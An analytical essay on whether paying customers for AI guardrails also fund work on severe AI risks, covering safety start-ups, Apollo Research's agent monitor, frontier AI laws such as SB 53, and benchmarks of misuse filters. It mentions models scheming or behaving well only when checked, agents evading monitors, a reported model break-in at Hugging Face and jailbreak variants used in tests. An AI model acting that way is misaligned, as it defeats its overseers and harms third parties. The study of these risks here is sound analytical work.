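Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has described how commercial demand could change a company that tests AI. In his example, the founders want to test the most advanced models because those are probably the most dangerous. They soon find that only a few companies make such models, while many other businesses would pay well for tests of their own applications. In a comment quoted in *Why AI safety should be for-profit*, Hobbhahn warned that founders can easily rationalise each step away from their original purpose.

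Some founders have met this problem. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, written by someone building a safety organisation called Coordinal Research, says that start-ups make money much more easily if they avoid the important safety problems. Outside cybersecurity and model testing, the writer found few large markets for work on those problems. The start-up Aligned AI began with alignment research, but its pitch to potential supporters also appealed to liability. Gorman, a co-founder, told them that companies would want its work partly to cut the costs of "PR and settlements when things go wrong".

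There seems to be no well-documented case in which customers' orders pulled a safety start-up away from severe risks. Harmony Intelligence comes fairly close. In *Third-Party Evals*, Pour (2024) described his company as "focused exclusively on catastrophic risk evals, red-teaming and audit". It had four research engineers and a legal form that gave its mission equal weight with shareholders' returns. In March 2025, its press release on Business Wire described it as a maker of defensive AI products that also tested AI systems for developers, businesses and governments. *Harmony Intelligence*, its entry in the CyberSecTools directory of security products, lists a service that checks customers' web applications for security flaws.

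The company moved towards something that ordinary businesses buy, but Pour presented this as a step in the original plan. In Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors*, he called cybersecurity "the first part of that important problem we're trying to solve". He also said that the company was developing its product with early customers, but did not say that they had changed its direction. Better defences against large cyberattacks may still serve the original purpose.

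Other cases are weaker evidence:

- Leap Laboratories began with a grant for research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. According to The AI Conference, it later chose agricultural biology as one of its first two markets, partly because of that market's size. But the grant page, *Jessica Rumbelow*, shows that its founder had planned from the start to support the research with commercial applications.
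- Conjecture's founders set it up in 2021 to expand applied alignment research, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. A copy of its home page from March 2026, preserved by Longterm Wiki, offers demonstrations and warns of hallucinations and leaked data. The page also promises the safe development of advanced AI, and a home page is a poor guide to how engineers spend their time.
- Goodfire once described its goal as "enabling a safe transition into a post-AGI world", where AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities. It now wants to build "safe and powerful AI". A critic in the discussion of *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* could not see how investors would get their money back unless Goodfire helped the leading developers train models. The post's author replied that this did not seem to be the main plan and that Goodfire had found clients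 for its scientific work.

OpenAI is a better-known example of a change in purpose. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* reports that OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024. About half of its safety researchers left that year, saying that the company had made safety a lower priority. This history suggests that commercial pressure can weaken a commitment to safety. But OpenAI makes its money from capable models rather than guardrails, so its history doesn't show that demand for guardrails caused the change.

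Mawby and Landes accept that many start-ups with a strong safety purpose will drift into capabilities work or easier markets. But they argue that grant-funded researchers can also drift, towards prestigious publications and whatever grantmakers like, and may spend years on the wrong problem without customers to correct them. Hobbhahn now argues that some products can both make money and reduce severe risks. Founders do face commercial pressure, but nobody has shown how often it changes what they work on.

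A non-profit is not always an option either. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. A researcher who loses a grant like that may have to choose between selling a product or service and giving up the work. For that researcher, a start-up that spends half its time on customers' web applications still leaves the other half for severe risks.

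## The view that commercial demand supports work on severe risks

Some people think that paying customers can steer safety researchers towards useful problems, as well as keep them employed. Marius Hobbhahn, who once warned founders about drifting into easier markets, made the fullest case for this in January 2026. He is mainly concerned with AI that can automate safety research, which he defines as competently running projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less confident that his argument holds for AI far more capable than people.

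Hobbhahn wants companies to build profitable products that also make AI systems safer. A product should speed up safety work specifically, and the company should have a clear reason to expect it to help with more advanced AI. Improving the product for customers should also reduce the risks from the most capable systems. A company that meets this last condition can respond to customers' complaints while still working on severe risks. Hobbhahn thinks such products are "an actively bad idea" if the commercial and safety incentives don't match.

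He sees promise in five fields: tools for testing models, monitoring and control of AI agents, interpretability, automated attacks that look for weaknesses, and computer security.

### How work for customers might transfer

The argument holds only if work on today's AI also helps with much more capable AI. Hobbhahn expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be language models of broadly the current design, with more training on longer tasks. If he is right, developers could adapt today's testing tools instead of starting again. Monitors could remain useful even if people can no longer follow a model's written reasoning, because agents will probably still write code and commands that people can read. He accepts that this should not convince anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical breakthroughs.

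For this view to hold, work on customers' problems also has to help with severe risks. Hobbhahn thinks the two sets of problems mostly don't overlap, but he describes two ways they can. A new method may serve both, for example when engineers adapt a good monitor to look for a different kind of failure. Some protections also work against several threats at once. If a bank limits who can open customer records, it can apply the same limits to an AI agent that misbehaves.

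Ordinary customers also provide far more evidence to learn from. Suppose a monitoring company reviews a million agent sessions a month, and agents leak a password in one session in a thousand and deliberately conceal sabotage in one in a million. The company gets about 1,000 leaks a month to study but only one case of sabotage, which it may well miss. It will soon get better at detecting leaks, but whether it also gets better at detecting sabotage depends on how much the two have in common.

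Hobbhahn's other reason for selling products is scale. He estimated that in 2026 or 2027 an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety work, such as AI systems that design tests or attack other models. He thinks investors usually act faster than charities. Other supporters of safety start-ups add that governments can more easily require a protection once companies can buy it.

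As the critics said of commercially useful work, companies with no interest in extreme risks might build these products anyway if they are profitable. Hobbhahn replied that the market would take years to develop by default, and that such companies would lack people who understand the risks. They would also tend to react to failures after they happen, which is too late for a catastrophe.

### What agent-monitoring companies sell

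Monitoring is Hobbhahn's clearest example because many businesses will want to watch their agents, and better monitoring methods can carry over to new kinds of failure. He acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

His own company, Apollo Research, is trying to do this. It studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to do what people want. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate product team. It also reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who can put the mission first, and it plans to add a second such seat when the board grows to six.

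Apollo Research's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent tries to delete part of the live customer database. According to the company's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher compares each action with the user's request before it runs, and blocks risky actions with an explanation. It also reviews each session and reports incidents to the security team.

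Apollo Research's sales pitch resembles a guardrail supplier's. Apollo's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) promises to detect failures "before they become liabilities". Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve* warns of exposed passwords and ruined projects, and offers Watcher for free. Watcher's default monitor draws on research into tens of thousands of real agent sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure.

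According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a month, and its users include multinationals and fast-growing companies that build agents. Because Watcher has a free version, this heavy use doesn't show how much customers will pay.

There is some evidence that commercial monitoring work also helps with severe risks. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team that works on both leaked secrets and scheming, improves its monitors with feedback from real use, and publishes findings for AI developers. Apollo has also tested the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own coding agents, and OpenAI is working with it to fix the weaknesses it found. So a company that sells monitoring to ordinary businesses is also improving monitors at two leading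 developers. But Apollo tested advanced models before it had a product, so it might have found the same weaknesses without customers.

Grants, rather than customers, paid for some of the research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo's work on monitors for scheming among 11 projects that shared more than $5 million.

Other start-ups have raised money for similar products:

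- Zenity raised $125 million to secure agents while they work, with backing from SoftBank, Hitachi and LG, as Dina (2026) reported in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*.
- Straiker raised $64 million to find, test and protect the agents that businesses use, according to Dina (2026), in *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*.
- Raindrop raised $35 million to monitor agents. "No one wants a rogue agent to go unchecked," wrote Metinko (2026), in *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*.
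- NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, raised $20 million. According to Dina (2026), in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*, it offers European banks and governments an alternative to American suppliers.
- Asymptote Labs raised $5.5 million for a tool that records what agents do. A Wall Street trading firm came across the founders while testing the tool on its own machines, according to AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M to Show Security Teams What Their AI Agents* (2026).

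These five announcements, made between June and October 2026, add up to about $250 million. They support Hobbhahn's prediction of strong demand but weaken his claim that the market would take years to develop by default. Founders who worry about extreme risks may now contribute most by looking for failures that customers haven't complained about.

### Whether deceptive agents are hard to sell

Some supporters go further and argue that alignment is a commercial need. A business is unlikely to trust an agent with its accounts if the agent invents test results or leaks data. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post called this a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the cost or loss of performance a developer accepts to make a model safer. It is negative when the safer model is worth more to customers.

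However, customers can only punish deception they discover. They could keep using an agent that behaves well only when it expects a check. Apollo Research reports that visible misbehaviour is falling in the most capable models, but questions whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe a grader rewards. It found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training developers use on commercial models, makes models seek rewards more.

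The worry that safer products help fund more powerful AI also applies to monitors. A reader who was considering building monitors raised it in a comment on Hobbhahn's post. Someone involved in Apollo's decision to build them replied that the risk was low, because helping ordinary businesses code faster would do little to advance the most capable models. The reader answered that developing those models would still become more profitable. That objection is harder to dismiss, although one monitoring product probably makes little difference to AI companies' revenue.

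Another argument for commercial safety work is that companies respond more to lawsuits, fines and nervous investors than to ethics. In January 2026, for example, xAI restricted its Grok chatbot's image tools amid public anger over sexualised pictures of real people and an investigation by California's attorney general. Supporters of for-profit safety want to sell safety work to companies under this kind of pressure. But the pressure on xAI followed harm to people who could complain, and companies feel much less pressure over a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

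### Which customers want safer AI

The strength of demand depends on who is buying. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) compare four markets in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expect established businesses to be cautious, particularly in regulated industries, where a failure could damage a company's reputation or make it liable. If businesses become the most profitable customers, developers may compete to make their models reliable and easy to understand. Gertz and Kilcrease expect this to bring "imperfect but nonetheless positive spillover benefits" for national security.

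Businesses may struggle to act on their caution, though. Developers publish a document called a model card with each new model, but the cards have no common format and are mainly for technical readers. A company can't easily use them to compare the risks of two products for its own purposes, so it may buy something riskier than it wanted.

Gertz and Kilcrease expect weaker demand from consumers, who may worry about criminals stealing their own data but care less about whether a product adds to wider cyber risks. Governments bear more of the losses from a catastrophe than any other customer, and can write safety requirements into their contracts. But they can also press developers to loosen protections for military or police use.

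When a developer uses a model only inside the company, no outside customer can demand protections. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that such a company may see less need for them because it assumes the public will never get the model. Commercial demand therefore has the least direct influence on internal use, which is where Anthropic expects AI sabotage to start. Monitors that businesses paid to improve could still help there, but only if the developer chose to use them.

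### The comparison with IT security

Hobbhahn compares the possible market for AI safety with IT security, which he puts at about 5–10% of the IT market. At that rate, a company that spent $10 million on AI would spend $500,000 to $1 million on making it safe. He adds that the share could be much lower if alignment proves easy, or much higher if safety becomes the main obstacle to using AI.

As data breaches became more expensive, companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks built large businesses on preventing them. Apollo Research describes Watcher as a mix of two existing kinds of security product, one for managing a company's devices and one for detecting and stopping attacks on them. AI developers can also buy these existing products to help protect model weights from theft. Ordinary companies' spending on preventing breaches has thus helped fund tools that also reduce a severe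 risk.

That market provided less support for software that many companies used but none owned. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A small group, mostly volunteers, had maintained OpenSSL, and several large technology companies began funding it only after the disclosure. Research on severe AI risks could be underfunded for the same reason, since everyone would benefit from it and each company could leave others to pay for it.

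Buying security does not guarantee that people will use it, either. Apollo Research cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypassed their organisation's security policies for AI code. For this reason, Apollo designed Watcher to interrupt people rarely. Security companies can also learn from frequent real attacks, whereas it would be too dangerous to improve protections against an engineered pandemic by trial and error.

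### Where transfer fails

Some important work has no obvious buyer. Hobbhahn gives the example of agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and pursue goals. He thinks organisations doing this work should probably remain non-profits. He says much the same about AI governance, apart from some consulting. Other research might earn a little money but never enough to interest investors.

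Even a product that addresses severe risks at first can move away from them. In one of Hobbhahn's examples, a company sells safety tests to AI developers, who then offer more money for tests of general ability and for training environments. In another, a company finds that its safety monitors sell better as a way to measure what agents can do. Sometimes the extra revenue will pay for more safety work later, so a founder may struggle to tell whether it is a good reason for the change or an excuse. Hobbhahn worries about this in his own case.

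One commenter argued that founders should first find a product that sells, even if it isn't the best one for safety, and build a second one later with more money and staff. That might work if AI advances slowly, but a founder who expects dangerous systems within a few years may not have time for the second product.

Progress in AI could also make today's methods less useful. Apollo Research now prioritizes research on how scheming arises over testing current models, because the tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Hobbhahn (September 2026) warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. A monitor that catches a careless agent today may miss a later one that can evade it. Customers have little reason to pay for research on models they can't yet buy.

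Agent monitoring also does not cover some severe risks. Watcher might stop a coding agent from deleting a bank's database, but it is not involved when someone asks a chatbot for help growing a virus.

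## The view that only law can make companies cover severe risks

Companies that buy AI products pay to avoid their own losses. But most victims of an engineered pandemic or a huge cyberattack would have no contract with the buyer of an AI product or with the developer of its model. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. Supporters of regulation conclude that customers will never pay for enough protection against severe risks, however many guardrails they buy, and that governments must require it.

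Suppose a developer could add a protection that costs $100 million a year and reduces the average annual damage from catastrophes by $500 million. If the developer's customers would suffer 2% of that damage, the protection saves them a total of $10 million a year. They won't pay $100 million for it, even though it saves society five times that amount. Each customer has even less reason to pay, because it benefits whether or not it contributes. The monitoring products that Hobbhahn favours might make the protection cheaper, but its price would have to fall by 90% before the customers' savings covered it.

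Law is not the only thing that can make companies cover severe risks, because several developers wrote frameworks and paid for safeguards before any law required it. Supporters of regulation can reply that a company may drop a voluntary promise when its rivals promise less, and Anthropic has loosened its original promise to pause. California's legislature gave another reason for regulation in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its law on catastrophic AI risks. According to the bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), some developers were not reporting enough to protect the public. SB 53 and similar laws impose duties on developers before harm occurs, while lawsuits might make them pay for harm to strangers afterwards.

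### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

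- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model for 1,000 unconnected frauds that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold.

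SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A large developer must:

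- publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
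- let employees who work on these risks report concerns anonymously.

Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, though employees can sue to enforce their whistleblower protections. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

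The duty to assess internal use covers an area where customers have almost no influence. But it did not cover everything that can go wrong there. OpenAI itself disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. It may have done so because most kinds of critical safety incident, as the law defines them, involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

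### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

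The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, lists four systemic risks that companies signing it agree to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from attack. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin a year later.

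*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these rules and several others up to June 2026. The table shows the main differences.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, with binding duties in the AI Act |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^25, or any model the EU's AI Office designates |
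| Main risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | The same | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Optional | Optional | Required, with exceptions |

Illinois's SB 315, also passed in 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside evaluation. The Trump administration opposes all three laws and has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

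The EU's rules are broader, but they also have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the Act's reporting duty for AI systems would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because "property" in that provision appears to mean physical objects. In its separate guidelines for AI models, the Commission tries to work around this problem.

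### The laws that sell guardrails

Most state AI laws deal with harms other than severe risks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the usual focus on bias, discrimination and consumer deception. ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the other subjects of state bills.

If a bank's chatbot reveals a customer's address, or its loan software offers worse terms to one ethnic group, particular people suffer and can complain. The bank can be liable under privacy or discrimination law, and it can buy a filter or a test that makes the failure less likely.

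SB 53 gives the bank no such reason to buy guardrail products. The bank could run its chatbot on a frontier model with every filter set to None and still comply, because the law's duties fall on the model's developer. The developer has to write a framework, assess its models and report to the state, and it can't meet those duties by selling the bank a better filter for insults. More regulation of severe risks therefore need not produce more demand for guardrail products, or vice versa.

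The EU's rules cover harms on both sides of this division. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to one person. A model developer in Europe may therefore have to report some of the harms that worry a bank's lawyers, as well as the disasters that its own framework covers.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to disclose what they do. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that this was no longer enough. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had favoured transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear. Detailed rules written then might have missed the real risks and forced companies to do pointless work. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could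 seriously threaten computer security.

His proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Every AI model above a certain level of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Either a public agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

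Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its lead. An executive order that month only created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models.

On July 23 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, with Democratic support. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, and vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, pushed for the bill to include rules on containing models, according to Kelley's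 *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require outside evaluators to check developers' models, but it would make blocking a model difficult. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed SB 53's casualty or damage figures, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

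The sharpest criticism came from people who had wanted Anthropic to push for strong rules. In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the main complaints are these:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
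- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the third parties an honest audit would protect have no say.

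Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the June proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for.

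Some of the draft fits the June essay, which also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the critics are right about the evaluators, because the draft dropped the government authorisation and inspection that Amodei had wanted for them.

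Both federal bills would override state laws on frontier AI but not laws on child safety, and Anthropic's draft would also preserve civil-rights law. If Congress passed a weak version, companies would still have many of their current legal reasons to buy guardrails, but states would lose much of their power over severe risks.

On November 18, a state report recommended that California set its own safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. As recently as June, CSIS found little support for shutdown powers. These are still recommendations, and because new California laws usually take effect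 the following January, a bill passed in 2027 might not apply until 2028.

### Disclosure without required protections

A developer can comply with SB 53 by writing a modest framework and following it. It can also weaken the framework later, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for a violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

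An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

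Defenders of SB 53 see disclosure as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that rules made too early may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own protections, having the government check their claims, and using the evidence to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 gives the government some means of checking companies' claims. It bars developers from knowingly misleading the public about catastrophic risk and from punishing the employees who manage those risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger.

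This defence was stronger before July 2026. A law meant to gather evidence about dangerous AI did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into another company's systems. Lawmakers could require such reports by widening the law's definition of an incident, without deciding which safeguards every developer must use.

### Which developers escape

Thresholds based on training costs go out of date quickly. SB 1047 and an early version of the RAISE Act applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. But *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) points out that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for only a few tens of millions of dollars. As training gets cheaper, a developer could build an equally dangerous model without being covered by such a law.

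SB 53 drops the cost test but keeps the computing test, which outsiders can find hard to apply. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. That count is hard to reconcile with Brookings' estimate of five to eight companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The EU's AI Office can act faster because it can designate a smaller model itself.

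Opponents of regulation object to its burden. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance costs and says that published reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses. But SB 53 lets companies redact both, and it exempts a start-up with $20 million in revenue from its heaviest duties. The objection is stronger against mandatory testing, which could cost a small developer a large share of its budget.

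Exempting small developers carries a risk, since a pandemic would be just as deadly if the model behind it came from a company with little revenue. California's legislature accepted this risk for now, but wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

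## Whether ordinary filters work against severe misuse

Hobbhahn's case for safety products depends on protections transferring from ordinary risks to severe ones, and filters offer a fairly direct way to check whether they do. In early 2025, the kind of guardrail a bank might buy to keep its chatbot out of the newspapers often failed to stop plainly worded requests for help with a chemical weapon. Such guardrails now usually stop these requests. Public tests of commercial filters provide much less evidence about whether they would stop a determined expert.

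### Five products in early 2025

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested large language model (LLM) filters that companies could buy or download. Their test, BELLS (Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Supervision Systems), contains 330 plainly harmful questions, 30 in each of 11 categories, along with 330 harmless and 330 borderline ones. They also made more than 5,000 disguised versions, called jailbreaks, meant to get past a model's restrictions. Each filter received one question at a time and either flagged it or let it through.

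The five products were Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. For comparison, the researchers asked six general-purpose models, including GPT-4, to reply 1 if a question was harmful and 0 if it was not. They tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 on the plain questions only. The table shows the percentage of plainly harmful questions that each system flagged, with GPT-4 representing the general-purpose models.

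| Category | Lakera | LLM Guard | NeMo | LangKit | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 63 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Malware and hacking | 90 | 0 | 93 | 53 | 7 | 80 | 97 |
| Physical harm | 79 | 0 | 97 | 10 | 0 | 79 | 100 |
| Economic harm | 70 | 0 | 87 | 43 | 10 | 70 | 87 |
| Fraud and deception | 83 | 3 | 90 | 27 | 0 | 87 | 97 |
| Disinformation | 47 | 0 | 87 | 47 | 3 | 47 | 70 |
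| Harassment and discrimination | 50 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 57 | 97 |
| Sexual content | 72 | 0 | 93 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 83 |
| Privacy | 53 | 3 | 93 | 13 | 10 | 43 | 100 |
| Expert advice | 43 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 30 |
| Government decisions | 80 | 0 | 77 | 27 | 20 | 57 | 73 |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed all 30 weapons questions. That sounds damning, but both products mainly look for the patterns typical of jailbreaks, and a blunt question about a bomb has none. Mariaccia and colleagues included them because real misuse is broader than jailbreaks, and a company might rely on one of these products for all of it. LLM Guard did flag about 80% of the disguised harmful questions. (The paper's summary table gives this as its rate for plain questions, but the category results show that the table has the two columns the wrong way round.)

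NeMo flagged all 30 weapons questions, as did all six general models. NeMo is also a general model, GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions. Thirty questions is a small sample, and a filter that catches 95% of such questions would have about a one in five chance of catching all 30. NeMo also flagged 18.9% of the harmless questions, probably too many for a bank to use it in a chatbot, while GPT-4 flagged 1.5%.

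Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use, and recommended building filters on strong general models. They also found that models answered some questions they had themselves classed as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these questions, and Mistral Large more than half. Making a model check each question before answering could therefore prevent some misuse without a separate product.

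### Thirty-three systems in 2026

In the follow-up, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. They tested 24 of them on 1,400 plainly worded requests, 100 in each of 11 harmful categories and 300 harmless, and two of the authors approved every request. They ran nearly every system five times, and also measured its speed and cost. These are some of the results:

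| System | Type | All harmful requests flagged | CBRN requests flagged | False positives | Seconds per request | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Specialised | 94.9% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 95.0% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 98.0% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
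| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 99.0% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 74.1% | 88.0% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 77.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 0.68 | $0.11 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Specialised | 52.9% | 51.0% | 1.7% | Not timed | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

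The best specialised filters now match the best general models at this task, and specialised filters are typically about five times as fast. They are also cheap. Screening 100 million requests with Qwen3Guard would cost about $13,000 at the price in the table, and a busy service that processed them in large batches would pay a few hundred dollars.

On average, the 24 systems flagged 90.5% of the CBRN requests. In a separate test on models' answers, the average was 93.4%. A few poor performers pull the first average down, and 13 of the 24 systems flagged at least 97%. The systems did much worse on academic cheating, plagiarism and spam, flagging 65.7% on average. So a company that buys one of the better filters to avoid embarrassment also gets a decent filter for blunt weapons questions.

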